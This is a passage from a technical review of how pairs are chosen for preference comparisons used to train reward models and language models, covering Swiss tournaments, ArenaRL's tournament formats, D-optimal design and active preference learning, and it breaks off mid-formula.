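A full round robin of 4,950 comparisons reached a correlation of about 0.96. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos report that Swiss InfoGain reached a higher correlation with a ninth of the data. At about 550 comparisons, Borda counts and Elo ratings with random pairs did worse than the Bradley-Terry fit, as did the mixed version.

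The paper's results for plain Swiss pairing are contradictory. It describes the full Swiss methods as the only ones that systematically beat Bradley-Terry at low budgets, but it also omits the plain Swiss tournament from most figures because of "consistently poor performance". The favourable evidence is therefore mainly for Swiss InfoGain.

A second experiment used budgets from 500 to 20,000 comparisons and 100 random seeds. Swiss InfoGain led over most of this range. The paper gives two different figures for the point where Borda methods overtake it, 16,000 and 17,000 comparisons. The researchers ran the round robin only in multiples of 4,950 comparisons, so neither figure can be a direct measurement for that method. Random pairs with a Bradley-Terry fit needed 20,000 comparisons to match the round-robin method.

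No method combined Swiss pairing with a Bradley-Terry fit, so the experiment can't separate the effects of pairing and scoring. Scoring clearly mattered, since Elo did worse than Bradley-Terry when both used random pairs.

Scoring may also explain why Quicksort, which had worked well for Maystre and Grossglauser, did so badly here that Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos left it out of the figures. They gave items Borda scores after each sort. One sort of 100 items takes about 650 comparisons on average, more than the small budget, and some items are compared far more often than others.

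### Two budgets and three formulas

To use nine times less data than a round robin, Swiss InfoGain would have to make only about 550 comparisons, but the paper later gives a figure of just under 2,500, about half of a round robin. The pseudocode doesn't show which figure is right, because as printed it compares all 4,950 pairs in every round. The actual program must have a rule for discarding pairs, but the paper doesn't give the cutoff.

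The paper's printed formula for the probability of a win also differs from the standard Elo formula. It uses powers of e instead of powers of 10 but keeps the divisor of 400, so a 400-point lead gives a 73% chance of winning instead of 91%. Yet the paper's own examples, 64% for a 100-point lead and around 90% for 400 points, match the standard formula.

Most of the pseudocode uses a third version, the Bradley-Terry formula with raw points and no divisor. An item that leads by only 5 points then wins 99.3% of the time. Fewer than 2% of random pairs are that close, so this judge almost never makes a mistake.

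We can check which version fits the reported results. With n comparisons per item, all between perfectly matched items, the error in an estimated strength is at least 347/√n points under the standard formula and 800/√n under the printed one. For strengths with a standard deviation of 200, the highest possible correlation is about

200 / √(200² + error²).

The following table leaves out ties. The round-robin column gives the expected correlation when items are scored by wins, and the last two columns give the best any pairing rule could achieve.

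| Formula for a win | Round robin | Limit with 550 comparisons | Limit with 2,500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed, with e | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Standard, with 10 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| No divisor | 0.98 | Close to 1 | Close to 1 |

Swiss InfoGain supposedly exceeded 0.96, which rules out the printed formula with either budget. Under the standard formula, a result that high would be impossible with 550 comparisons and barely possible with 2,500. With the nearly perfect judge, either budget could be enough.

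The late crossover also suggests that the judge is nearly perfect or the baseline is badly fitted. Under the standard formula, a random pair provides about 0.17 units of information on average, compared with 0.25 for an evenly matched pair. A good Bradley-Terry fit to about 3,800 random pairs should therefore do as well as any pairing rule can with 2,500 comparisons. The reported crossover is about four times later. If the judge almost never errs, most random comparisons have an obvious result, and adaptive pairing can save many more comparisons.

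Another ambiguity could invalidate the result. The paper defines p, which the pairing rule uses, in terms of the items' true strengths. The program presumably calculates p from the current ratings instead. If it doesn't, Swiss InfoGain chooses its pairs using the very strengths it is supposed to estimate. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos link to their code, so others could check this and rerun the experiment with each formula.

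### Ties favour somewhat unequal pairs

Even if the program followed the description of the judge exactly, the closest pairs would not be the most useful ones. A third of comparisons between equal items end in a tie, and both Elo and Borda treat a tie as half a win. The Fisher information in such a score, under the standard Elo formula, is:

| Gap in Elo points | Chance of a tie | p(1 − p) | Information, with ties as half a win |
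|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 20% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 200 | 12% | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 400 | 5% | 0.08 | 0.10 |

A pair 100 or 200 points apart is more informative than an even match. Random pairs average about 0.18, so perfect matching would have no advantage over them. Swiss InfoGain probably gains a little from its imprecise ratings, because they lead it to choose some pairs that are not quite even.

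This depends on the tie rule and on counting a tie as half a win. A tie is evidence that two items are close, and a scoring method that used this evidence would get more information from even matches. Annotation teams that allow ties would need to choose the pairing rule and the scoring method together.

### A weak Bradley-Terry baseline

The Bradley-Terry program starts with all strengths at zero and adjusts them in 20 steps. In each step, an item's strength changes by 0.01 times the difference between its actual and expected points. The first step ranks items by their points minus half a point per comparison. Later steps gradually account for the strength of each item's opponents.

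With the budget of 550, or 11 comparisons per item, this procedure gets less than halfway to the best fit under the standard formula. With 50 per item it gets more than 80% of the way, and with 100 it almost reaches the best fit. The program then rescales the strengths to a standard deviation of 200, which makes the numbers larger but doesn't complete the adjustment for opponents.

The comparison at 550 comparisons may therefore be unfair to random pairs, although stopping the fit early also prevents extreme estimates when data are scarce. Under the standard formula, the short fit can't explain why random pairs did worse than Swiss InfoGain at 10,000 comparisons. It could explain the result if the judge was nearly perfect, because the true gaps would be hundreds of Bradley-Terry units, too large for 20 small steps to reach.

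Adaptive pairing may well keep some advantage after these problems are fixed, since the plain Swiss rule and its relatives did well in other simulations. But the plan for an annotation project should not rely on the claims that Swiss InfoGain beats a round robin with a ninth of the data and that random pairs need many times its budget.

### What the simulation left out

The simulated judge had no shared biases or cyclic preferences and never clicked carelessly. The only noise was the chance built into each comparison. All 100 items belonged to one pool, as if a team had collected 100 answers to the same prompt. At 2,500 comparisons, each item takes part in 50, compared with three for each answer in the earlier example of 200 prompts with eight answers each.

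Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos acknowledge that their work covers only how preference data is collected. A reward model must also spread what it learns over every step of a task or every token, a small piece of text that a language model produces. They don't claim their methods replace Bradley-Terry models or active learning, in which a model helps choose its own training examples. They also acknowledge the delay between Swiss rounds. There seems to be no published replication or reply.

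### A better simulation

The most important change is to score every pairing rule with the same Bradley-Terry fit, run until the estimates stop changing, with a small penalty to keep them finite. Webb and Picinali already used one fit for all their methods, as did Mikhailiuk and colleagues. Ajayi and Mitra also separated pairing from scoring. Among items of nearly equal strength, their rule gives priority to the pair with the fewest earlier comparisons.

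A simulation for preference data could use these settings:

| Part | Settings |
|---|---|
| Items | 200 prompts with 8 answers each, and one pool of 100 answers |
| Comparisons per item | 3, 7, 11 and 50, where the number of pairs allows it |
| Standard deviation of strengths | 50, 100 and 200 Elo points |
| Pairing rules | Random, random with equal numbers per item, Swiss by wins, Swiss InfoGain, full expected information |
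| Judge | Standard formula, with and without ties |
| Annotator errors | 0, 10 and 25% flipped answers, with and without a bias towards longer answers |
| Cycles | None, and three groups of annotators with different priorities |

Swiss rounds give every item about the same number of comparisons, but ordinary random pairing doesn't. The simulation therefore needs a version of random pairing that compares every item equally often. Otherwise, a benefit of equal comparison counts could be mistaken for a benefit of pairing items of similar strength. Each run should also test every pairing rule on the same items with the same strengths, so that a lucky draw doesn't favour one rule.

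For the eight-answer prompts, the main measure should be how well each rule orders the answers within a prompt. A separate test on random pairs could check whether the estimated gaps predict win rates correctly. When annotators have different priorities, no single true order exists, so the simulation should compare predicted win rates with the actual win rates across all annotators.

A simulated judge is only as realistic as its formula, so the next step would be to replay real human judgments, as Mohammadi and Ascenso did with images and videos. That requires people to judge every pair of answers to each prompt. For 200 prompts with eight answers each and six judgments per pair, a team would need 33,600 judgments. It could replay three judgments from each pair and estimate the reference ranking from the other three, so that no single mistaken judgment affects both.

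AI judges make a trial run cheaper. *SABER-Math* compared its Swiss rankings with those from a full round robin and counted the differences after each number of rounds. A human evaluation confirmed that the ranking after the chosen number of rounds nearly matched the full one. With such a complete set of judgments, one could test the same number of random pairs without further annotation.

The last stage is to train one reward model on Swiss pairs and another on the same number of random pairs, then test both on randomly chosen pairs of answers to new prompts. If the two models disagree on 10% of test pairs, testing them on 10,000 pairs would estimate the difference in their accuracy with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. Each method would also need several training runs, since two runs on the same data can differ by more than that.

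Developers could then use each reward model to train a language model and compare the results. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) made this kind of comparison for a method that chooses pairs based on the reward model's uncertainty. With fewer than 20,000 preference labels, the method matched standard training on 200,000. But it also updated the models as labels came in and changed the training signal, so the tenfold reduction in labels isn't due to the choice of pairs alone. A test of Swiss pairing should keep everything else in the training the same.

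## ArenaRL: tournaments among the outputs of a model in training

Developers can also use a tournament to train a language model without a reward model. The model writes several outputs for one prompt, an AI judge compares them in pairs, and their final ranks become the training signal. *ArenaRL*, which a team at Alibaba published in January 2026, does this for tasks with no single correct answer, such as planning a trip. The team tried five tournament formats with otherwise identical training, and the Swiss system came fourth.

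Unlike chess players, the outputs are new at every training step, so no ratings carry over from earlier tournaments. The outputs also tend to grow more alike, because training makes high-ranking kinds of output more common.

### From ranks to a training signal

Each item in the tournament is a complete attempt at the task, including the model's reasoning, its use of tools such as map searches, and its final answer. In a group of N outputs, the one with rank R, counting from 0 for the best, gets the reward

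r = 1 − R / (N − 1).

The program then calculates each output's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the output's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. With eight outputs, the advantages run from +1.53 for the first to −1.53 for the last, in steps of 0.44. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

The usual alternative is to have the judge score each output separately. *ArenaRL* avoids this because such scores are noisy and can hide real differences among similarly good answers. Ranks, however, can show differences that aren't real, because their spread is always the same. The more alike the outputs are, the more chance determines the signal. If all eight are equally good, one still gets a signal of +1.53 and another −1.53 by luck.

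Random ranking errors mostly slow training rather than misdirect it, because they differ from prompt to prompt and largely cancel out over many prompts, unless the judge has a consistent bias. The useful part of the signal is proportional to Spearman's correlation between the estimated and true ranks. In the eight-item example from the first section, where the judge made no mistakes, this correlation was 0.93, so the advantages would contain 93% of the ideal signal plus an error about 37% as large as the ideal signal.

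### Five formats for eight outputs

The format with the fewest comparisons compares every output with one anchor, which the model writes by always choosing the most probable next token. A full round robin uses the most comparisons because it compares every output with every other. The Swiss format pairs outputs with identical win-loss records for three rounds and breaks ties by Buchholz score. Double elimination starts from a random draw and removes an output after its second loss.

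The team's own format, seeded single elimination, combines an anchor with a knockout:

1. The model writes the anchor and seven ordinary outputs.
2. The judge compares each of the seven with the anchor and gives both a score.
3. These scores determine the seeding, from 1 to 8.
4. The first knockout round pairs 1–8, 2–7, 3–6 and 4–5, as Burstein pairing does in chess. The winners play on until one is left.
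5. Outputs rank by how far they got. Among those that went out in the same round, the judge's scores decide the order.

The anchor comes from the current model, so it improves as the model does and stays reasonably close in quality to the outputs it is compared with. A fixed reference answer would soon lose almost every comparison.

To compare the formats, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on travel planning and tested it on Open-Travel, a benchmark with 250 queries. The win rate is the share of comparisons, leaving out ties, in which judges preferred the model's answer to a reference answer. Before reinforcement learning, it was 16.4%. The developers' post on Tongyi Agent lists the costs and results of all the formats except the round robin:

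| Format | Comparisons for eight outputs | Mean win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| One anchor | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9% |

Swiss pairing needed only two fewer comparisons than seeded elimination, but the resulting model's win rate was 4.2 points lower. Swiss pairing did barely better than the single anchor, which took 7 comparisons. Seeded elimination almost matched the round robin with half as many comparisons.

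### One task accounts for the difference

Open-Travel has five tasks with 50 queries each. In one of them, the model has to find places near a given location. The other four are route planning, comparing means of transport, and planning one-day and multi-day trips. Separating the first task from the rest changes the picture:

| Format | Finding nearby places | Average of the other four tasks |
|---|---|---|
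| One anchor | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Swiss | 43.0% | 24.6% |
| Double elimination | 52.4% | 24.6% |
| Seeded single elimination | 69.9% | 23.2% |
| Round robin | 66.3% | 24.5% |

On the other four tasks, Swiss pairing did as well as the round robin and slightly better than seeded elimination. It beat seeded elimination on three and lost only on multi-day trips. Its poor overall result comes almost entirely from the search for nearby places.

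If each query counts as one win or loss, the difference between two mean win rates has a standard error of about 4 points, so the overall gap between Swiss and seeded elimination could be chance. The 27-point gap on nearby places is too large to come from the choice of test queries alone, but it could reflect differences between training runs. The researchers report one result per format and no measure of variation between runs.

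Other runs suggest that the score on this task is unstable. When the team trained a model without first showing it example solutions, its score on nearby places rose from 0 to a peak of 71% at step 160. In *ArenaFlow*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) also used the ArenaRL method without examples, and their model scored 47% after 120 steps. If the score climbs quickly at some point in training, a format that improves the model slightly faster could look far better at a fixed stopping point.

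Qwen3-Max, an Alibaba model, judged the tournaments and was one of the two judges in the final test, so the win rates partly measure how well the trained model learned to match Qwen3-Max's preferences. This applies to every format, but a format that reproduces the judge's preferences more faithfully also reproduces its biases more faithfully. The test judges agreed with human evaluators 73.9% of the time.

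### Did Swiss pairing need a starting order?

ArenaRL attributes the worse results of Swiss and double elimination to the lack of a good starting order or to too few comparisons. Seeding matters in a knockout because without it the two best outputs can meet in the first round. The results partly fit this explanation, since double elimination had the same budget as seeded single elimination but a win rate 2.3 points lower.

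However, a Swiss tournament can also start from an initial order, which chess organisers base on ratings. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), which ranked AI debaters, describes a seed ranking as part of the format. Neighbours in the list are paired, and the list is sorted again by wins after each round. ArenaRL compared an unseeded Swiss tournament with a seeded knockout, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of seeding from that of the format.

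The formats also broke ties differently. The Swiss version used Buchholz scores, which depend only on wins and losses, while both elimination formats used the judge's graded scores, which can distinguish a narrow loss from a bad one. The tie-break orders six of the eight outputs in both Swiss and single elimination. Three Swiss rounds leave six outputs tied with others on wins, as in the eight-item example, and single elimination removes four outputs in the first round and two in the second.

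A fairer test would give the Swiss system the same anchor and tie-break. Seven comparisons with the anchor followed by two Swiss rounds would take 15 comparisons, one more than seeded elimination. The researchers could also run every format on the same saved outputs and compare the ranks with those from a round robin. This would measure ranking accuracy without variation between training runs, and repeating it would require only more judge calls.

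A three-round Swiss tournament also has few rounds in which to correct an unlucky result. Its last round mostly pairs outputs of similar quality, where AI judges make more mistakes and cycles are more common.

### More outputs or more comparisons

The number of outputs per group mattered more than the format. With seeded elimination, the mean win rate was 20.8% for groups of two, 32.5% for groups of eight and 41.8% for groups of 16. Seeded elimination among 16 outputs takes 30 comparisons, about as many as a round robin among eight, which had a mean win rate of only 32.9%.

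For about the same amount of judging, the larger group therefore gave a win rate almost 9 points higher, though this again seems to rest on single runs. The model has to write twice as many outputs, which takes a lot of computation if each one involves many searches. But a tournament can only rank the outputs it is given, and a larger group is more likely to include an unusually good one for the model to learn from.

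The choice between a round robin and a format with fewer comparisons also matters more for larger groups. With 16 outputs, a four-round Swiss tournament takes 32 comparisons and seeded elimination takes 30, while a round robin takes 120. The team did not report a Swiss result for groups of 16.

### WATERFALL: a better result for Swiss pairing

*WATERFALL* (Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues, 2026) also compared tournament formats inside a training process, and Swiss pairing did well. In this system, an AI model writes ten reward programs, short pieces of code that score an agent's performance in a simulated world. A separate agent trains on each program. An AI judge then looks at images of the agents' behaviour, and the tournament determines which programs to keep as examples for improving the others.

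The comparison used saved images from one game, in which the agent must find a key, unlock a room and defeat a guardian. It tested a five-round Swiss tournament against a round robin and king of the hill, where the current winner meets each remaining agent in turn. The match counts and costs are totals across two checkpoints, after 1 million and 10 million training steps.

| Format | Matches | Cost | Shared with the round robin's top three, early | Shared, late |
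|---|---|---|---|---|
| King of the hill | 18 | $2.97 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Swiss | 49 | $8.48 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Round robin | 90 | $15.40 | – | – |

At the later checkpoint, the Swiss tournament and the round robin produced the same top three in the same order. This was an easy case, because two agents solved the game in all three test episodes, two others solved it once and the remaining six never did. At the early checkpoint, every agent failed, and the two formats agreed on the winner but not on the full top three.

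The exact match was also partly luck. In nine repeated Swiss tournaments on the later images with versions of GPT-5.2, the two successful agents always took the first two places. Third place went to four different agents and never to the one that came third in the original comparison. In four of the nine, it went to an agent that had not solved the game at all.

Several differences could explain why Swiss pairing did better here than in ArenaRL. The game has a clear goal, so the judge could recognise success. With three episodes per agent, the judge preferred the agent with the higher measured success rate in 94% of comparisons. The Swiss tournament also covered 54% of all possible pairs, compared with 43% in ArenaRL. Finally, WATERFALL needs only a few good programs from each tournament, while ArenaRL uses the rank of every output, including those in the middle, where Swiss rankings are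 weakest.

WATERFALL ranks agents, and each episode is only a sample of what an agent can do. A successful agent came first in only 16 of 30 trials when the judge compared one episode per agent, but in all 12 trials when it compared three. Swiss pairing also benefited from averaging over many cases when Chen and colleagues ranked whole language models. ArenaRL ranks individual outputs, so the only way to rank one more reliably is to judge the same output again.

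Triantafyllidis and colleagues also continued training using each format to make the selections. The Swiss branch had the highest return, ahead of the round robin. They do not take this as evidence that Swiss rankings are more accurate, since both formats had produced the same top three from the saved images. The difference could come from anything that happened later in training. The same caution applies to ArenaRL, which reports only results after training.

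### What later systems use

ArenaFlow, a 2026 successor to ArenaRL from Alibaba, kept seeded single elimination with an anchor, used groups of 16, and did not test the Swiss system again. Its judge also identifies the steps that helped an output win, and steps from later rounds count for more because the opponents there have won their earlier rounds. Without this extra weight, the win rate on Open-Travel fell from 55.4% to 51.1%. A Swiss tournament would need a different rule, since its last round also includes comparisons between outputs that have lost every earlier one.

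ArenaRL's knockout used 240 judge calls for eight groups of 16 outputs, while a method that compares every pair used 960. Training took 1 hour 16 minutes with ArenaRL and 2 hours 2 minutes with the other method. A knockout must finish each round before starting the next, which is a serious drawback with human annotators but evidently matters less with an AI judge. ArenaRL also had the higher win rate, 35.9% against 32.2%, but the other method started from a different model and judged only the final answers.

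*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) uses a round robin and Elo ratings when every output needs a reward, and a randomly drawn knockout when only the best one is needed. *Reasoning Arena* compares each new output with a small, regularly updated pool of earlier ones and fits a Bradley-Terry model to the results. The earlier outputs link the new ones, much as the essays with fixed scores did in the study by Verhavert and colleagues.

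ArenaRL uses an existing AI model to judge the outputs, then uses their ranks to update the model that wrote them, without training a reward model. Because the reward depends only on rank, stretched scores like those in the essay studies do no harm if the order is right. But a format that produces good ranks for ArenaRL does not necessarily produce good training pairs for a reward model.

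## Choosing pairs to train a reward model

A team with money for 10,000 comparisons could give 400 answers 50 comparisons each. That would measure every answer's strength to within about 50 Elo points, which is precise for a tournament. The team could instead compare one pair of answers for each of 10,000 prompts, but that would measure the strength of any single answer very poorly. The second plan is probably still better for training a reward model. The model must score answers that nobody has compared, so a comparison is useful to the extent that it helps the model learn the features of good answers.

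The reason is the number of weights the model has to learn. The simplest reward model is a weighted sum of features from a pretrained language model. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B and 8,192 for LLaMA 70B. A comparison provides evidence only about the features in which the two answers differ, and the differences among 400 answers can point in at most 399 independent directions, no matter how many comparisons the team collects. Pairs from 10,000 prompts can cover all 4,096 directions for the 7B model. Pretrained features make the task easier than this suggests, because a few directions may account for most of what people like. But comparisons among 400 answers can't correct errors in the 7B model's weights along the other 3,697 directions.

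Extra comparisons on the same prompt soon become partly redundant. Four answers make six pairs, so 10,000 comparisons would cover every pair for 1,666 prompts. Three of the six feature differences determine the others, since the difference between A and C is the difference between A and B plus that between B and C. The other three comparisons reduce noise but add no new direction. Likewise, a three-round Swiss tournament of eight answers makes 12 comparisons but covers at most seven independent directions.

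### What one comparison teaches

Let w be the list of weights and d the first answer's features minus the second's. The reward gap is w·d, and the first answer wins with probability p = σ(w·d). If we record a win as 1 and a loss as 0, the log-likelihood of one comparison changes with the weights at the rate

(result − p) × d.

The Fisher information is the expected outer product of this rate with itself. Since the result has a variance of p(1 − p), one comparison contributes p(1 − p) ddᵀ, and the whole dataset contributes

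I = Σ p(1 − p) ddᵀ.

With plenty of data, the inverse of I approximates the covariance of the estimated weights. The predicted gap between two new answers whose features differ by v then has variance of about vᵀI⁻¹v. We can therefore use the matrix to estimate how precisely the model will predict the gap for pairs that no annotator has seen.

Suppose a reward model has two features, accuracy and clarity, each with a true weight of 1. The last column of the table is p(1 − p) times the squared length of the feature difference.

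| Pair | Difference in accuracy and clarity | Reward gap | p(1 − p) | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near copies | 0.1, −0.1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| One more accurate, the other clearer | 1, −1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| One better in both | 1, 1 | 2 | 0.105 | 0.21 |

The near copies are a perfectly even match, but 100 comparisons of them provide only as much information as one comparison of the second pair. Swiss pairing would treat the two pairs alike.

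Another limit of even matches is that a model trained only on pairs like the first two could not learn that accuracy and clarity are good. Those pairs show whether accuracy matters more than clarity, but they would be just as even if both weights were 0 or −1. The third pair supplies the missing evidence, although its outcome is easier to predict. In general, comparing two answers with exactly equal rewards reveals nothing about the overall scale of the weights. Swiss tournaments partly avoid this problem because their first rounds include lopsided pairs.

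If the model has only one feature, with a true weight of 1, the information about that weight is p(1 − p) times the squared gap. It peaks at a gap of 2.4, where the better answer wins 92% of the time and the information is more than seven times as high as at a gap of 0.5. So a fairly lopsided match is best for learning how much a feature counts, even though an even match is best for measuring the gap between two answers. Careless annotators move the best gap closer to zero. If 15% of their choices are reversed at random, it is about 1.7.

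### D-optimal design

A team needs a single number to compare whole sets of pairs. D-optimal design uses the determinant of I and picks the set that maximizes it, which minimizes the volume of the region of plausible weights.

In the two-feature example, suppose the team divides 100 comparisons between the second and third kinds of pair. If n are of the second kind, the even pairs, the determinant is 0.5n × 0.21(100 − n). It is zero if all the pairs are even and highest if half are. With an equal split, the standard error is 0.28 for the difference between the two weights and 0.44 for their sum. Using only even pairs would reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.20 but leave the sum unknown.

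Shen and colleagues applied this to reward models with several layers. They treated the output of the second-to-last layer as the features, used the current model's predictions for p, and retrained all the layers after each batch of labels. Finding the best 500 pairs among 20,000 exactly would take far too long. They therefore calculated how much the determinant would fall if each pair counted slightly less, and kept the pairs with the largest effect. That effect is proportional to

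p(1 − p) × dᵀM⁻¹d,

where M is the information matrix of the whole pool. A pair scores high if its outcome is uncertain and its feature difference is unusual. The shortcut scores each pair separately, so it could select two unusual pairs that are almost the same. A second version also counts the information from earlier batches, which steers new comparisons towards directions that the data doesn't yet cover.

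The experiments tested eight selection rules on answers from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. The prompts came from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets, with ten answers to each of 40,000 training prompts. Existing reward models labeled the pairs in place of annotators. In each round, the program drew 500 prompts and chose 125 to 1,000 pairs to label. The tests measured how well the new reward model ranked 500 answers to each of 2,000 unseen prompts, and how good its top choice was.

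Both D-optimal rules did better than the other rules, and their results varied less over five runs. The other rules included choosing the pairs with p closest to 0.5, as Swiss InfoGain does, and choosing the pairs with the largest predicted gap. Shen and colleagues describe the ideal pair as having a moderate reward gap and a large difference in features. The D-optimal rules also worked better with smaller batches. Retraining on 10,000 labels took a few minutes, so frequent updates were practical, although human annotators would have to wait for each new batch.

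Allowing comparisons between answers to different prompts usually helped every rule, and the closest-pair rule most. This is probably because two answers with equal scores are often similar when they respond to the same prompt, but seldom when they respond to different ones. The reward models that replaced annotators here could score any answer, but people may not be able to say whether a recipe is better than an answer about tax law.

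A Swiss tournament among answers to the same prompt could use feature differences to choose pairs. Within each score group, an annotation team could pair the answers whose features differ most, instead of pairing by rating as chess organisers do. This seems to be untested, but it would keep the matches fairly even while avoiding pairs of nearly identical answers.

### Settling every preference

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that D-optimal design uses labels on pairs where the better answer is already clear from the data. Suppose the estimated gap between the two answers is 2 ± 1.5 in one pair and 0.2 ± 0.6 in another. The first estimate is less precise, but its whole interval is above zero, so we already know which answer is better. The second interval runs from −0.4 to 0.8, so we don't yet know which answer is better in that pair.

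Their simpler method chooses the pair with the largest remaining uncertainty:

half-width of the interval − size of the estimated gap.

This is 0.4 for the second pair and −0.5 for the first, so the method chooses the second. Unlike Swiss InfoGain, it favours close pairs only while their order is unclear.

In one example, each of d pairs depends on its own feature. All have a gap of 1 except the last, which has a small gap ε. A rule that reduces the largest uncertainty spreads labels almost evenly, so every pair gets as many labels as the hardest one needs, and the total grows like d/ε². The new method stops labelling the easy pairs early and needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, these expressions equal 10,000 and 200, though the theorem leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

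Zhao and Jun prove a more general guarantee for a second, more complicated algorithm. Earlier guarantees for this kind of problem covered only the worst case, while this one depends on how hard the actual pairs are. Its main term is the highest ratio of variance to squared gap for any pair, when the labels are divided to make that highest ratio as low as possible. The number of labels any reliable method needs grows with the same quantity. Ignoring constants, logarithmic factors and the guarantee's other terms, the upper and lower bounds are within a factor of 1.2 of each other if no gap exceeds 2, and within a factor of 7 if gaps go up to 4.

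The proof assumes a linear reward, known features and labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. At the end, the algorithm must also collect a new label for every comparison, because its confidence bound doesn't hold for pairs it chose using earlier results. Researchers studying essay grading met a similar problem when adaptive pairing spread their scores too far apart.

Zhao and Jun tested the simpler method on Anthropic's preference data against five others: random selection, the closest pairs, the least precisely known pairs, D-optimal design, and a rule that checks pairs in random order and picks the first one still in doubt. Each prompt had one fixed pair of answers, so the methods chose which prompts to label, in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, the simpler method was consistently the most accurate on unseen pairs. D-optimal design did well early but improved little after that.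 The closest-pair rule started slowly and almost caught up.

They also had the reward models pick the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two other reward models, acting as judges, on average preferred the answers picked by the models trained with the new method, at all three label budgets. The advantage over D-optimal design was among the smaller ones, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

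The closest-pair rule failed badly in a test on synthetic data. Of 100 pairs, 60 had clear gaps of 0.61 to 1.00 and varied features. The other 40 had gaps below 0.1 and, apart from those gaps, all differed in the same feature direction. The rule used most of its labels on these 40 hard pairs, which gave little information about the other directions. After 20,000 labels, it had settled far fewer preferences than any other method, including random selection. Zhao and Jun designed the data to have this structure, but near copies in a real dataset could cause the same problem.

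Their goal also gives close pairs more weight than a reward model may need, because it counts every wrong preference equally. Choosing an answer that is worse by 0.05 does much less harm than choosing one that is worse by 2.

### Choosing pairs with large gaps

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and looks for pairs in which one answer is much better. For each prompt, 30 language models, ranging from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, write one answer each. Twenty small networks then predict each answer's reward, and the spread of their predictions measures the uncertainty. An AI judge labels one pair for each of 64 prompts, the networks train on the new labels, and the process repeats.

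The paper introduces two selection rules:

- Double Reverse Thompson Sampling (DRTS) draws two random sets of plausible rewards. It takes the best answer from one set and the worst from the other.
- DeltaUCB picks the pair whose gap could be largest. Suppose the predicted rewards are 3 ± 0.5 for A, 1 ± 0.2 for B and 1.5 ± 1.5 for C. The gap could be as large as 2.7 between A and B, but 3.5 between A and C, so the rule compares A with C.

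Melikidze and colleagues compared these with seven other rules. They used each set of pairs to train a reward model, and separately to fine-tune a language model by direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a reward model. They tested the reward models on the benchmark RewardBench 2 and the language models on four tests of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general quality. The table gives the gains over the starting model in percentage points, averaged over four collections of prompts. The quality gaps come from one of the four collections, where the judge scored answers from 1 to 5.

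| How the rule chooses two answers | Quality gap | Gain, reward model | Gain, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two probably strong answers (MaxMinLCB) | 0.2 | 22.4 | 1.0 |
| Two probably strong answers (DTS) | 0.3 | 23.3 | 1.6 |
| Most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | 0.5 | 28.7 | 1.6 |
| Random | 1.0 | 28.3 | 4.3 |
| Always the same small and large model (DeltaQwen) | 1.6 | 11.7 | 13.9 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.6 | 31.9 | 10.9 |
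| DRTS | 2.8 | 30.6 | 10.6 |
| Best and worst of all 30 (MaxMin) | 3.3 | 32.8 | 12.1 |

For fine-tuned models, large gaps helped. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB gave better results than training on 60,000 random pairs. MaxMin did slightly better still, but it requires the judge to score all 30 answers to every prompt, so it is a poor choice when labels are expensive.

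For reward models, the size of the gap mattered much less. InfoMax chose pairs with half the average gap of random pairs, yet its reward models were about as good as those trained on random pairs. DeltaQwen's pairs had larger gaps than random pairs, but its reward models were by far the worst, probably because every pair came from the same two language models. Melikidze and colleagues also conclude, because random selection did well, that variety matters more than quality gaps for reward models.

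The two new rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, may not be better than random pairs for training reward models. In the main run on the UltraFeedback prompts, they gained 31.2 and 33.9 points, compared with 27.8 for random pairs. When the researchers repeated both with five random seeds, the average gains were only 27.7 and 28.2. They had also tuned the active rules using the RewardBench 2 score itself, which favours settings that scored well by chance, while random selection has nothing comparable to tune. The rules' advantage for fine-tuned models remained in the repeated runs, with average gains of 11.4 and 10.1 points compared with 4.6 for random pairs.

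Even that advantage depends on the training method. With SimPO, an alternative to DPO, random pairs gained 16.6 points, DeltaUCB 17.5 and DRTS 18.1, but results typically varied by 1.5 points between seeds. With another alternative, IPO, DRTS led random pairs by 3.5 points but DeltaUCB by only 0.3. Much of the benefit of large gaps may therefore be specific to DPO.

Swiss pairing was not among the rules tested. The nearest equivalents are DTS and MaxMinLCB, which match strong answers with each other, as a Swiss tournament does in its later rounds. Both led to worse reward models than random pairing on all four prompt collections. But a Swiss tournament also matches weak answers with each other and starts with random pairs, so its data would be more varied. The results are a reason not to use most comparisons on the best answers, though InfoMax's good results suggest that small gaps between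 paired answers do little harm by themselves.

DRTS's gain also depends on which models produce the answers. Limiting the pool to the 15 largest models cut the gain after fine-tuning from 11.2 to 1.7 points. With five of the largest models and five of the smallest, the gain was 9.0 points. A team that samples all its answers from one model may have few large gaps to choose from, whatever rule it uses.

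### Allowing for a biased judge

An AI judge's bias may cancel out over random pairs but not over the pairs that an active rule selects. In *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (September 2026), Du, Zhang and colleagues adjust the information matrix to account for this. They assume that the judge's preference is the human reward gap plus a bias that depends on known features, such as a difference in length.

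For one quality feature and one bias feature, the information that remains about human preferences is

A − C²/D,

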